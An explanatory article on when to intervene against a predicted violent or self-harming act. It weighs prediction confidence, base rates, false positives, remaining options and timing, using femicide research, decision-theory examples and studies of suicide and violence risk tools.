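# When to stop a predicted harmful act: certainty, remaining options and timing

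## What is the choice between acting early and acting late?

Someone who expects another person to do serious harm has to decide whether and when to step in. Police officers, psychiatrists and designers of safety machinery all face this decision. Early on, mild measures may be enough, but the expected act may never happen. Later, the evidence is usually better, but there is less time to use it. The *interceptor* is the person, institution or machine that predicts the act and can intervene to stop it. The *lead time* is the time between an intervention and when the predicted act would happen.

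### One man at four moments

Suppose a man may attack the partner who is leaving him. He is invented, but his behaviour follows the eight stages described in *Intimate Partner Femicide* (Monckton-Smith, 2020): the man's history before the relationship, its early phase, the relationship itself, a trigger, escalation, a change in thinking, planning, and the killing. *Intimate Partner Femicide* reviewed 372 killings of women by current or former partners between 2012 and 2015, then studied 25 such killings in depth. The trigger was overwhelmingly a separation, whether real, threatened or imagined.

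Six months before the attack, the couple still live together, and she has begun to talk of leaving. A relative could know that he dictates her routines and a former girlfriend once reported him for harassment. Every record Monckton-Smith found of such a man's earlier life contained abuse, control or stalking. The same facts fit a great many men who will never kill anyone. But almost every remedy is still available. A friend can talk to him, he can enter treatment, she can find advice and somewhere else to live, and British police can tell her about his past under a disclosure scheme.

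One week before, she has moved out. He follows her, threatens suicide, has looked up ways to kill and has bought a knife. Her neighbours may notice him following her, but only someone with access to his searches and purchases would know the rest. Treatment is now too slow. The police can still arrest him for stalking, a court can order him to stay away, and she can move to an address he does not know. Monckton-Smith describes a case in which police arrested a man for stalking the wife he had recently split from and found in the boot of his car everything he needed to abduct, subdue and kill her.

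One hour before the attack, he is driving to her new home with the knife. A friend he has confided in would be fairly sure what he means to do. There is time to warn her or to have a patrol stop the car, but not for much else.

One second before, he is standing over her with his arm raised, and anyone present can see what he is about to do. Only someone already in the room can try to stop him, probably by force, which may injure either of them.

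*Prediction confidence* is the probability, given the evidence at a particular moment, that the man will commit the act if nobody intervenes. The *option set* is the interventions that could still prevent the harm at that moment. Each intervention has a *burden*, the harm or loss of freedom it imposes on him, which is very small for a conversation and severe for imprisonment or shooting. The *point of no return* is the last moment at which he or the interceptor can still stop the act, and the two may reach it at different times. A patrol ten minutes away cannot prevent a blow that will land in five minutes, but the man can still decide not to strike. *Desistance* means that he gives up the plan without anyone stopping him.

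*Early prevention* means stepping in while the person expected to cause harm is still undecided or only preparing. *Last-moment interception* means waiting and blocking the act just before the harm occurs. A *staged response* starts with light, reversible measures and moves to stronger ones only if the evidence grows.

### Two errors and the base rate

The interceptor can go wrong by burdening a man who would never have attacked, or by leaving alone a man who then attacks. The first man is a *false positive*, someone flagged as a future offender who would not have committed the act. The second error mainly harms the victim.

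Failing to stop an attack is a more visible error than detaining someone who would not have attacked. A missed attack leaves victims and may lead to an inquiry. After a mistaken detention, no attack follows, so it looks exactly like a success. This difference affects how institutions behave. In *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, an article on the compulsory detention of mentally ill people, Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968) wrote that hospital psychiatrists and courts tend to protect themselves from censure by holding patients until any possibility of danger has passed. They also cited testimony that patients who left against a hospital's advice adjusted about as well as patients the hospital had chosen to release.

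How many false positives a test produces depends heavily on how rare the act is. The *base rate* is the share of a population that will commit the act without intervention. The *positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who would really have committed it. Two more figures describe the test itself: its sensitivity, which is the share of future offenders that it flags, and its specificity, the share of non-offenders that it clears. Then

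positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The numerator counts the people whom the test flags correctly, and the denominator counts everyone it flags.

Suppose 1 person in 100,000 will commit a certain attack, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for both future attackers and everyone else. In a population of 10 million there are 100 future attackers, and the test flags 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 9,999,900 people, which is 99,999. Of the 100,098 people flagged, 99 are future attackers, or about 1 in 1,000.

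"99 per cent accurate" does not necessarily mean a 99 per cent chance that a flagged man is dangerous, though many people would read it that way. Patients and doctors can misread medical tests in the same way. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* explains that about 86 per cent of men with prostate cancer test positive on a common blood test. That figure differs from the chance that a man who tests positive has cancer, so it does not show that a positive result almost certainly means cancer.

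Livermore and colleagues made the classic use of this arithmetic against preventive detention. They assumed that 1 person in 1,000 will kill and that a test is right 95 per cent of the time. Among 100,000 people it would pick out 95 of the 100 future killers, along with 4,995 people who would harm nobody. If the criminal law prefers to let ten guilty men go free rather than make one innocent man suffer, they asked, how could anyone defend locking up fifty-four harmless people to stop one killer? (Their own figures give nearer fifty-three.)

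The ten-to-one ratio does not directly apply to predicted killings, because a guilty man who is acquitted has already done the harm he was charged with, whereas the victim of a future killer is still alive when the decision is made. The argument is also about confinement. Fifty-three unnecessary conversations would do much less harm than fifty-three unnecessary detentions, so the burden of a measure matters as much as the number of mistakes.

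The base rate also depends on the group being examined. Livermore and colleagues considered a group whose members kill at five times the ordinary rate, and found that using the same test would mean detaining about ten harmless people for each dangerous one. With the 99 per cent test, the positive predictive value is about 9 per cent where 1 person in 1,000 will attack, 50 per cent where 1 in 100 will, and 92 per cent where 1 in 10 will. Lead time affects the predictive value because evidence that emerges over the months places the man in groups with higher base rates. At first he is known only to belong to the group of all men, then to the group of controlling men whose partners are leaving, and then to the far smaller group of men who follow a former partner and have just bought a knife.

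The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one group to the next. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats them as stable for practical purposes, with the caveat that they can vary with the population. The assumption seems less reliable for violence. A test that distinguishes killers from ordinary citizens by detecting threats and stalking may do much worse among men who all threaten and stalk.

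### Two claims about time

The case for waiting depends on predictions becoming more certain as the act approaches, while the case for acting early depends on fewer measures remaining over time, with those that remain being more forceful and harder to undo. Calculating the best moment to act requires knowing how far each claim is true. Both are plausible, and the example above was built to fit them, but they are empirical claims and could be false.

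The interceptor's confidence can fall as well as rise. A knife in the man's bag raises it, and a new job in another city might lower it. Confidence should not rise on average if the interceptor's estimates have good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the predicted acts happen. Suppose it gives each of ten men a 10 per cent chance of attacking, a week ahead. By the last hour it may put one of them at 91 per cent and the other nine at 1 per cent each. The average is still 10 per cent, but the extra week has helped the interceptor distinguish the one man from the other nine.

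The stages seem to follow steadily from one another partly because all of Monckton-Smith's cases ended in a killing. The cases therefore cannot show how many men passed through the same early stages and went no further. She states that control breaks down in many more relationships than end in homicide, and that escalation does not inevitably lead to the next stage.

In around 30 per cent of the 372 killings, the death came within hours of the apparent trigger. Monckton-Smith suspects that these men went through the usual final stages very fast, though she acknowledges that they may have reacted spontaneously. Either way, someone who waited for clear signs after the trigger would have had hours at most to intervene. Another man planned for more than a year, but even planning that long may stay hidden, since signs of planning often came to light only after the killing.

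Some measures become available only late. The police cannot arrest a man for stalking before he stalks, or take away a weapon that he has not yet bought. The last available measure is also not always the harshest. In one of Monckton-Smith's cases, a woman woke to find her former partner astride her, strangling her. He stopped when she persuaded him that she would take him back, and she managed to call the police. But he remained dangerous, and he killed his next partner in almost identical circumstances when she left him.

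In a later report for the Home Office, Monckton Smith (2022) describes a risk of serious harm that grows along the sequence, with opportunities to halt it at every stage. This supports the first claim but qualifies the second, because many options can disappear while some remain.

### The idea of "pre-crime"

Attempts to identify criminals before they commit a crime date back at least to the late nineteenth century, when the Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso held that some people were born criminals and could be identified by their physical features.

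The word "precrime" comes from Philip K. Dick's story *The Minority Report*, in which an agency called Precrime uses three mutants with foresight to arrest people for murders they have not committed. The story appeared in the magazine *Fantastic Universe* in January 1956, according to The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Minority Report* (2017), and Steven Spielberg's 2002 film made it widely known. The mutants see a week or two ahead at most. The agency routinely puts the culprit in a detention camp a week before the act, although a week would leave time for gentler measures. Its head admits that his prisoners "have broken no law" and that in a sense they are innocent. No one can check the prediction afterwards, because the arrest prevents the murder that would have confirmed it.

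Criminologists later took up the term "pre-crime". In *Pre-crime and post-criminology?* (2007), Zedner used it to describe a shift in criminal justice, from mostly dealing with wrongs after the fact towards treating crime as a risk to prevent. Three years later, in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Pre-crime and pre-punishment*, she warned against using the word casually, because it labels as criminal something that has not occurred and may never occur. She thought the label made coercive measures look more justified than they were. Her examples came from British law and included a terrorism offence under which someone who buys a map with the required intent can be sentenced to up to life imprisonment.

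British police are now turning to such predictions for violence against women. They are considering about a hundred AI projects, according to Observador's *Polícia britânica prepara versão de "Minority Report" com introdução de IA* (2026), which cited *The Telegraph*. One plan would use predictive tools to watch the 1,000 men who seem most likely to reoffend among those already punished for sexual offences against women and girls. Past offenders have a higher base rate of offending than the whole population, so a much smaller share of the men flagged should be false alarms, but starting with them doesn't correct poor data. Internal audits of a British police system that estimates who is likely to offend found some of its results unreliable, according to Exame's *Polícia do Reino Unido desenvolve ferramenta de IA para prever crimes* (2026), which drew on an investigation by *WIRED*.

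### Accuracy and speed

An interceptor can improve in accuracy or in speed. Accuracy is the ability to tell, at a given lead time, who will commit the act and who will not. Calibration alone does not provide this, because an interceptor that gave every person in the country the same 1 in 100,000 chance of committing the act could be perfectly calibrated and still useless. Speed is the ability to turn a warning into an effective block in very little time.

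Greater accuracy allows earlier action, because the interceptor can reach high confidence while gentle measures are still available. Greater speed lets the interceptor wait until closer to the act and still stop it, which leaves more time to gather evidence and for the man to change his mind. Whether superhuman accuracy would remove the trade-off is therefore a separate question from whether superhuman speed would make it best to wait until the last moment.

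The ability to predict an act and the ability to stop it can exist separately. A sister who has read the man's diary may be right about him six months ahead but live too far away to help in the final hour. A bodyguard at the woman's side might stop almost any attack without having known in the spring who would attack her. In Dick's story, the last murder took place five years before the story opens. Precrime had known the killer's name, the victim's name, the place and the exact moment, but the man slipped past its teams and killed his victim anyway.

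## How is the best moment to act calculated?

The calculation compares what an intervention would achieve now with what the interceptor could expect to achieve by waiting. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem. *Open challenges for Machine Learning based Early Decision-Making research* (Bondu, Achenchabe and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision-maker who sees random values one at a time and knows their probability distribution. After each value, the decision-maker either stops and takes the reward on offer or looks at the next value.

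One of their examples is an urn that holds a known number of $1 bills and a known number of "anti-bills", each of which costs the player $1. The player may stop drawing at any point. With one of each in the urn, the game is worth 50 cents on average, even though the contents add up to zero. Half the time, the player draws the bill first and stops with a dollar. The other half, the player draws the anti-bill first, then draws the bill and breaks even. The 50 cents comes from being able to choose after seeing the first draw. Waiting can be valuable to an interceptor for the same reason, because what it learns may change what it does.

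### The value of acting and the value of waiting

Let p be the prediction confidence at time t and H the size of the harm. The measure available at that time has a chance s(t) of preventing the harm, and it imposes a burden c(t) whether or not the person was going to act. Harm and burden have to be in the same units, which already takes a contestable judgement. Then

value of acting at time t = p × s(t) × H − c(t)

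Never intervening counts as zero. Acting therefore beats doing nothing whenever p is greater than c(t) ÷ (s(t) × H). That is not enough to justify acting now, because the interceptor could also wait and act later. If V(t) is the value of the interceptor's position at time t, then

V(t) = the larger of [p × s(t) × H − c(t)] and [the expected value of V(t + 1)]

The value of the interceptor's position, V, is either the value of acting now or the average value of its position at the next moment, whichever is greater. The average covers everything the interceptor might learn in the meantime, including that the man has given up or has already attacked. In both cases V is zero, because there is nothing left to prevent. The interceptor will face the same choice at the next moment, so the calculation starts at the last possible moment, when the only alternative to acting is to do nothing, and works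 backwards. Designers of aircraft collision-avoidance systems solve models of this kind by computer.

### A worked example

Suppose an interceptor has flagged 1,000 people, of whom 50 will each commit an act that causes 1,000 units of harm (all figures here are invented). It can offer support to all 1,000 a month before the act, detain a smaller group a day before, or use force at the last minute.

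| Moment | Measure | People affected | Future offenders among them | Acts prevented among those offenders | Burden per person | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | Support | 1,000 | 50 | 60% | 1 | 29,000 |
| A day ahead | Detention | 90 | 45 | 90% | 20 | 38,700 |
| The last minute | Force | 51 | 50 | 70% | 200 | 24,800 |

Support prevents 30 acts, which avoids 30,000 units of harm at a burden of 1,000. Detention misses five offenders but prevents 40.5 acts on average, avoiding 40,500 units at a burden of 1,800. Force prevents 35 acts and avoids 35,000 units, but its burden is 10,200. Detention, the middle moment, therefore has the largest net benefit, at 38,700 units, compared with 29,000 for support and 24,800 for force.

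The recursive formula gives the same answer for a single flagged person. A month ahead, confidence in the prediction about him is 5 per cent, so supporting him is worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 − 1, or 29 units. If the interceptor waits, there is a 9 per cent chance that the person will turn out to be one of the 90. Confidence would then be 50 per cent and detaining him would be worth 430 units, so waiting is worth 0.09 × 430, or 38.7 units, which is more than supporting him now. If he is one of the 90 a day ahead, the interceptor detains him, because waiting for the last minute is worth at most 250 units.

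The average prediction confidence across the 1,000 people is still 5 per cent after the wait, but the evidence makes an expensive measure worth using. Detaining all 1,000 a month ahead, even if it worked just as well, would be worth only 25,000, less than the value of support.

Acting at the earliest moment, through support, would be best if support prevented more than about 79 per cent of the acts instead of 60, or if detention prevented less than about 68 per cent instead of 90. It would also be best if the day-ahead evidence identified 34 or fewer of the 50 offenders, or if each detention had a burden above about 128. The same would be true if each act caused less than about 76 units of harm, because the burden of detention would then outweigh the extra harm it prevented.

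It is harder to make the last minute the best time to act. At its present burden, force would have to prevent nearly 98 per cent of the acts. Even if force did no harm, the 35 acts it prevents would be worth only 35,000, which is not enough. Making the predicted harm more serious would not help either, because detention prevents more acts than force at a lower burden.

The middle moment is best largely because detention is the most effective of the three measures in the example. If effectiveness fell steadily from the start, acting early would look much better. The example also allows only one measure at one moment, although a real interceptor could offer support first and detain later. It gives a burden on an innocent person the same weight as a burden on a future offender.

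### A threshold that moves

Each measure has a threshold, which is the probability of the harmful act at which acting and doing nothing are worth the same. In the example, the threshold is about 1 in 600 for support, 1 in 45 for detention and 2 in 7 for force. The interceptor's confidence that the people it would act on will commit the act also rises, from 5 per cent for support to 50 for detention and 98 for force, and is above the threshold each time. Waiting is still better a month ahead, even though the confidence is already thirty times the threshold.

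Horvitz and Rutledge (2013), in *Time-Dependent Utility and Action Under Uncertainty*, describe a threshold that changes over time in Protos, an experimental program from the late 1980s for decisions in emergency medicine. The threshold is the probability of a disease at which two treatments have the same expected value. If treating that disease does less good with every minute of delay, the threshold rises, and the doctor needs to be surer of the diagnosis to choose that treatment.

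In one test, a patient had a racing heart and very low blood pressure. The cause was either congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, or hypovolemia, too little blood in the body. Doctors treat the first by removing fluid and the second by giving it, and either treatment could kill a patient who has the other condition. While Protos waited, it calculated upper and lower bounds on the probability of heart failure, which gradually converged on the exact value without any new evidence.

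After 115 seconds the lower bound passed the threshold, and Protos recommended treating for heart failure. Horvitz and Rutledge then lowered the patient's blood pressure and made the treatment lose value eight times as fast. Protos gave the same recommendation after 30 seconds, before the bound had reached the threshold, because more calculation was no longer worth the delay. When delay does enough harm, it is better to act on a rougher estimate, even if the threshold is rising.

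Faster decay sometimes lengthened the wait instead of shortening it, because the threshold moved along with the narrowing bounds and stayed between them. Protos also calculated only one step ahead, so one more step of calculation could seem worthwhile several times in a row while the patient's prospects kept getting worse. Someone watching a dangerous man could make the same mistake by deciding every evening to wait one more day. Horvitz and Rutledge responded by extending the program's calculation to two or more future steps.

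An intervention can also do harm by disrupting something that was going well. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a threshold for interrupting AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. Interrupting does more good than harm only if the probability of failure is greater than d ÷ (r + d), where r is the share of runs that would have failed that it rescues, and d is the share of runs that would have succeeded that it ruins. If r is 30 per cent and d is 10 per cent, the threshold is 25 per cent. If d is larger than r, the threshold is above 50 per cent, however accurate the predictions are. Where agents usually succeeded, most of the damage came from interruptions at the first two steps, when the run was often already on course. The paper recommends measuring r and d in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before switching interruptions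 on.

### How much evidence is enough?

The interceptor also needs a way to weigh evidence as it comes in. The statistician Abraham Wald devised one in the 1940s, the sequential probability ratio test, for choosing between two hypotheses, here that a man will attack and that he will not. After each observation, the interceptor calculates how much likelier all the evidence so far is under the first hypothesis than under the second. The interceptor keeps watching until this ratio passes an upper or a lower limit, which depend on the error rates the interceptor will accept. If both error rates are 5 per cent, the test ends when the evidence is about 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other. If the ratio passes the lower limit, the interceptor concludes that the man will not attack and can stop watching him.

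Suppose a man who will attack is twice as likely to show a warning sign on any given day as one who will not. Five such signs in a row would be 32 times as likely if he will attack than if he will not, which is well past the limit. But if only 1 in 1,000 such men attacks, the probability that he will is still only about 3 per cent. The interceptor therefore has to take account of the base rate and the burden, as well as the error rates, when setting its limits.

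*Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) explains that Wald's test gives the optimal stopping time if the observations are independent and the tester can calculate the likelihoods. Pieces of evidence about a person are rarely independent. If a man searches for knives online and then buys one, the purchase adds less evidence than it would have without the search. Statisticians have extended the test to dependent observations, but the extended version's guarantees hold only as the observation period grows without limit, so they are little use to someone who has to decide by a deadline.

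In early classification of time series, the subject of Renault and colleagues' paper, observations can depend on one another and there is a deadline. A program receives a series of measurements, for example from a hospital patient or a power grid, and has to classify the series before it ends. The total penalty is the sum of the penalties for a wrong answer and for delay. Researchers usually set the same penalty for every error and increase the delay penalty in proportion to time.

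Bondu and colleagues argue that the penalty for delay should instead grow without limit as the time left to respond runs out, because any response takes some minimum time. A constant penalty would imply that a response could be completed instantly. In the interceptor's model, s(t) falls to zero once a patrol can no longer arrive in time, but the loss can't exceed H.

Renault and colleagues compared nine published methods with three simple rules: answer at once, answer at the very end, or answer as soon as confidence passes a fixed threshold. With equal penalties for errors and a steady penalty for delay, the fixed threshold was among the four best, alongside methods that estimate future penalties. In another test, the penalty for a missed anomaly was 100 times that for a false alarm, and the penalty for delay grew exponentially. The best method overall was then Economy, which estimates the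 penalty for answering at each later moment and answers when it expects no later moment to have a lower one. The fixed threshold dropped out of the top group but still did well, because the delay penalty became large only after about 60 per cent of the series, and by then confidence had generally passed the threshold.

The second test is closer to the interceptor's situation, since a missed attack is usually much worse than a false alarm and time can run out abruptly. Its results favour looking ahead over waiting for a fixed level of confidence. But Renault and colleagues chose the data for that test partly because classification improved over time, so their results don't show that predictions generally improve with time. They also left for future work the case in which the penalty for delay depends on the true answer. An interceptor always faces this case, because delay does no harm if the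 man was never going to attack.

### Why waiting longer can make the decision worse

An interceptor can always ignore extra evidence, but collecting it takes time. Kao, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Timing decisions as the next frontier for collective intelligence*, make this point about animals deciding when to flee or migrate. A little waiting improves the decision, but a long wait makes it worse because the longer an animal spends working out the best moment to leave, the more likely it is that the moment has already passed.

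In the 1,000-person example, the last-minute evidence identifies all 50 offenders and wrongly flags one person, while the day-ahead evidence identifies 45 offenders and wrongly flags 45 people. If the interceptor could have the last-minute evidence a day ahead, detention would be worth 43,980, which is 5,280 more than with the day-ahead evidence. But by the time the last-minute evidence arrives, only force is available, and using force instead of detention lowers the value by 19,180.

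Kao and colleagues also point out that being too late is often far worse than being too early. An animal that flees too soon misses some food, while one that flees too late gets eaten. They use a simple model to show that the animal should aim to leave earlier than its best estimate of the ideal time, by a margin that shrinks as the estimate improves. An interceptor that is unsure when an act will happen needs a similar margin. If its errors about the time follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of an hour, it must be in place two hours before its estimate to keep the chance of being too late to about 2 per cent. If the standard deviation is five minutes, ten minutes is enough.

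Waiting can also change who is left to help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models a planner with a limited number of places on a programme that prevents harms such as losing a home or dropping out of school. Each person has a fixed chance of coming to harm in each period. Every period, the planner checks each person for a warning sign, which people at higher risk are more likely to show. The planner then ranks people by how many signs they have shown. Anyone who comes to harm leaves the group, and the programme can no longer help them.

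The planner's estimate for each remaining person improves with every period, but the ranking of the group can get worse. The people at highest risk are the easiest to pick out, even from thin evidence, and they tend to come to harm first. Those who remain are harder to tell apart. Using some approximations, Shirali and colleagues prove that the ranking can improve in the next period only if

variance of risk ÷ (1 − average risk)² − a term that shrinks like 1 ÷ √t < a constant ÷ t

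Here t is the number of periods so far, and the variance and average cover only the people still in the group. The right-hand side is the benefit of another observation, which shrinks as observations accumulate. The left-hand side is the damage done by losing high-risk people, which is greater when risks are more unequal.

Shirali and colleagues then look at when the planner should give out all the places, assuming the programme always works. They derive a date after which waiting cannot increase the total benefit. This date comes earlier when risks are very unequal or when there are many places.

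Waiting can reduce the amount of harm prevented, even if it gives the planner perfect information. Suppose that 10 people out of 100 each have a 50 per cent chance of coming to harm every month, and the other 90 have a 5 per cent chance. Each person's chance of showing a warning sign in a given month is the same as their chance of harm. The programme has ten places, and there are four months of risk ahead. If the planner fills the places after seeing one round of signs, it prevents about 5.4 cases of harm on average. If it waits another month, about five of the ten high-risk people will already have come to harm. Even if it then knew everyone's risk exactly, it would prevent only about 5.1 cases.

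In an earlier version of the paper, Shirali and colleagues warned that their results alone do not favour early or late help in any particular setting. Their simulations held more of the budget back when most people had very low risks. In their model, the people at risk are the ones who come to harm, and their risk never changes. An interceptor deals with people who may harm others, and a violent man's risk may rise or fall within an afternoon. The same effect would still arise if the most dangerous men tended to act soonest. Some of the men in Monckton-Smith's study killed within hours of the apparent trigger, and an interceptor that spent a week ranking such men more accurately would act too late to stop them.

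Even if this model is right, a planner may not be able to identify the best date. In *Waiting Buys Exactly Two Moments*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) show that watching a group for two periods reveals only the averages of the risk, its square and its cube. Each extra period reveals two more averages. Two groups can match on all of these and still have different best dates, and observing more people for the same number of periods would not distinguish them.

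AlHamidi and colleagues constructed a matching pair of groups for each of 30 settings. After two periods of observation, the groups in 29 of the pairs had no best date in common. After four periods, only three pairs did not. The resulting mistakes usually caused small losses. In the median pair of the 29, every rule risked losing at least 1.4 per cent of the achievable benefit, and in the worst pair at least 6.3 per cent. Longer observation often settled which date was best, but in most of those cases the date had already passed. When the evidence settled which of the remaining dates was best, that date was much more often the current one than a later one.

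### When a mistake cannot be undone

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land. A planner who waits can still build later, but cannot restore the wilderness after building. They showed that a planner who expects to learn more should be slower to build than average costs and benefits alone would justify. Economists call the value of keeping the choice open *option value*.

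On this reasoning, an interceptor should be slow to use a measure that cannot be undone. But the predicted harm may be irreversible too, which is a reason to act sooner. Suppose a man has a 50% chance of carrying out an attack that would cause 1,000 units of harm, and evidence arriving tomorrow will show whether he is going to attack. A measure with an irreversible burden of 200 units would certainly stop him, today or tomorrow. Using it today is worth 0.5 × 1,000 − 200, or 300. Waiting is worth 0.5 × (1,000 − 200), or 400, because the interceptor would spare him the burden if he turned out to be harmless. The option value of waiting is therefore 100.

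That assumes he will not attack tonight. If he is going to attack and there is more than a 25 per cent chance that he will do it before the evidence arrives, the interceptor should act today.

Now suppose the measure is detention, with a burden of 20 for the first night and another 180 only if tomorrow's evidence incriminates the suspect. Acting today is then worth 390, and a chance of just over 2.5 per cent that an attacker would strike tonight is enough to justify it. The full burden on a guilty man is unchanged, but the interceptor can act on a tenth of the risk because it can release an innocent man after one night.

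Few interventions are fully reversible. Releasing the man does not give him back the night he spent in a cell, or a job he lost because of it. The standard early-classification problem treats every decision as final, and Bondu and colleagues list revocable decisions among the problems still to be solved. Reversal also depends on evidence continuing to arrive after the intervention. While the man is in a cell, no one can observe whether he would have bought a knife or driven past his former partner's house.

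## How much more certain does prediction become as an act approaches?

Waiting is useful only if the evidence improves. Years ahead, an interceptor has little more than criminal records and medical histories. In the last days it may see threats or preparations, and in a laboratory it can measure brain activity in the last second. Researchers have mostly studied these periods separately, with different people and different measures, so their figures do not form a single curve.

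Many of the studies report the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who went on to commit the act had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

### Years and months ahead

The Violence Risk Appraisal Guide-Revised estimates how likely a man is to commit another violent offence within 5 to 12 years of his release. Its AUC for violent reoffending is 0.66, according to *An Efficient Measure of Sexual Interest in Children*, so a man who reoffends scores lower than one who does not about a third of the time. All 12 items are static (they describe a man's history or other facts that rarely change), so his score is much the same ten years before an attack as on the day of the attack.

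Fazel and colleagues pooled studies of many tools for predicting violence. *Hierarchical machine learning model integrating clinical history and nursing observations* reports that they found a median positive predictive value of about 41 per cent, so about 59 of every 100 people rated high-risk were false positives. The tools were better at ruling violence out. More than 90 per cent of the people rated low-risk did not commit violence.

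The largest recent studies concern suicide and self-harm. The person at risk is also the victim, but the prediction problem is similar because the acts are rare and may be planned or impulsive. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies covering 35 million records. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms flagged 45 per cent of the people who later died by suicide and 46 per cent of those who later went to hospital for self-harm. They also flagged about 5 per cent of everyone else. At the rates of suicide and self-harm typical of those studies, 6 per cent of the people flagged for suicide would die by suicide, and 17 per cent of those flagged for self-harm would go on to harm themselves.

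Spittal and colleagues concluded that the algorithms were no better than older risk questionnaires and too inaccurate for deciding who should get treatment. Algorithms had looked more accurate in case-control studies because of the design, in which researchers select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not. Algorithms flagged 82 per cent of self-harm cases in those studies, against 46 per cent in the follow-up studies.

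A good AUC can also be misleading because it doesn't reflect how rare the act is. *Predictive Performance of Machine Learning for Suicide in Adolescents* gives a pooled AUC of 0.84 for suicide attempts, but most of the people flagged could still be false positives.

These are five of the follow-up studies of suicide that Spittal and colleagues list, in order of how far ahead they looked:

| Period | Sample | Sample size | Suicides flagged | Other people flagged | Positive predictive value |
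|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Danish patients leaving psychiatric hospital | 180,795 | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| 90 days | US patients seen in specialist mental health care | 3,596,725 | 48% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 180 days | US veterans treated as psychiatric inpatients | 126,800 | 45% | 4% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | South Korean general population | 111,843 | 66% | 21% | 0.3% |
| More than 1 year | Iranians who had attempted suicide | 3,790 | 53% | 30% | 14% |

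The predictions do not improve as the period gets shorter. The highest positive predictive value comes from the longest period and the algorithm that was worst at telling the two groups apart. It is high because 8.4 per cent of the Iranian sample died by suicide.

The likelihood ratio removes the effect of the base rate. It is the share of future cases that an algorithm flags divided by the share of other people it flags. Across all the follow-up studies of suicide and self-harm in Spittal and colleagues' list, the median ratio is 7.0 for 90-day predictions and 5.9 for predictions covering more than a year. The difference is small given how much the samples and outcomes varied.

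One reason is that a shorter forecast period is not the same as a shorter lead time. An algorithm that predicts suicide within 30 days usually uses the same kind of hospital records as one that predicts it within a year, so its evidence is no more recent. The base rate is also lower over a shorter period. In an example from Spittal and colleagues, 6.5 per cent of patients leaving a psychiatric hospital harm themselves within a year and 2.1 per cent within four weeks. With a likelihood ratio of 20, much better than the algorithms usually achieved, the positive predictive value would be 58 per cent over the year but only 30 per cent over the four weeks. Those four weeks are still unusually dangerous, since they contain almost a third of the year's cases.

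*Identifying key risk factors for intentional self‐harm, including suicide* describes a model that predicts each month which people receiving treatment for opioid dependence in New South Wales will harm themselves in the next 30 days. It identified 69 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 16 per cent of the other patients. On average it flagged 5,160 of 28,000 people a month, of whom only about 450 had not been flagged the month before. The model mostly identifies people who remain at higher risk for months, rather than detecting when one of them is about to act.

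### Weeks and days ahead

In the weeks before a planned attack, there may be evidence of the plan. Specialists in threat assessment look for *warning behaviours*, such as a fixation on one person, the purchase of a weapon, or *leakage*, which means telling someone else about the plan. The Safe School Initiative, a study published in 2002 by the US Secret Service and Department of Education, examined 37 attacks at American schools. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person had known that the attacker was considering or planning the attack. Only about one attacker in six had threatened the target directly.

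An interceptor that relied on direct threats would therefore have missed most of these attackers. Leakage was much more common, but we cannot tell from these attacks how many other people talked about or prepared for an attack and then gave up. The killings Monckton-Smith studied have the same limitation.

Desistance, or giving up a planned act, is very hard to measure. Researchers would have to follow everyone who threatens or prepares, including people who tell nobody and then give up. They would also have to do this without intervening, which would be irresponsible when someone has a target and a gun.

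Repeated self-harm offers a rough comparison, because people who reach hospital after self-harm have already gone beyond threats and preparation. Spittal and colleagues use figures in which 16 per cent of these patients harm themselves again and return to hospital within a year, and 2 per cent die by suicide. So even after a recent act, most patients go the next year without a recorded repetition. But these patients had received hospital care, and not all of them had meant to die. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how many people abandon a planned suicide, and an even less reliable guide to how many abandon a planned murder.

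### The last day

Staff in psychiatric wards and secure homes use the Brøset Violence Checklist to predict violence within 24 hours. They give a person one point for each of six signs: confusion, irritability, boisterousness, verbal threats, physical threats and attacks on objects. In *Predictive Validity of the Brøset Violence Checklist in a Secured Institution*, Hvidhjelm and Holst (2025) tested the checklist at a Danish home for offenders with intellectual disabilities. They compared 153,262 ratings of 102 residents with 1,325 severe violent incidents over two and a half years.

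Residents committed severe violence in the 24 hours after a little under 1 per cent of all ratings. The figure was 4.9 per cent for scores of 1 or more, 10.7 per cent for scores of 3 or more, and 24.8 per cent for scores of 6, when a resident showed all six signs, including threats and attacks on objects. Each extra point multiplied the odds of violence by about 1.6. The signs clearly helped to predict severe violence, but even residents who showed all six usually did not commit it within 24 hours.

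The checklist also missed most of the violence. About 74 per cent of the incidents followed a score of zero, and only 4.7 per cent followed a score of 6. An interceptor that waited for the strongest evidence would have been right more often when it acted, but would almost never have acted in time.

Some apparent false positives may have been cases of successful prevention. Staff had training in preventive measures, and a resident with a high score may have calmed down because staff stepped in.

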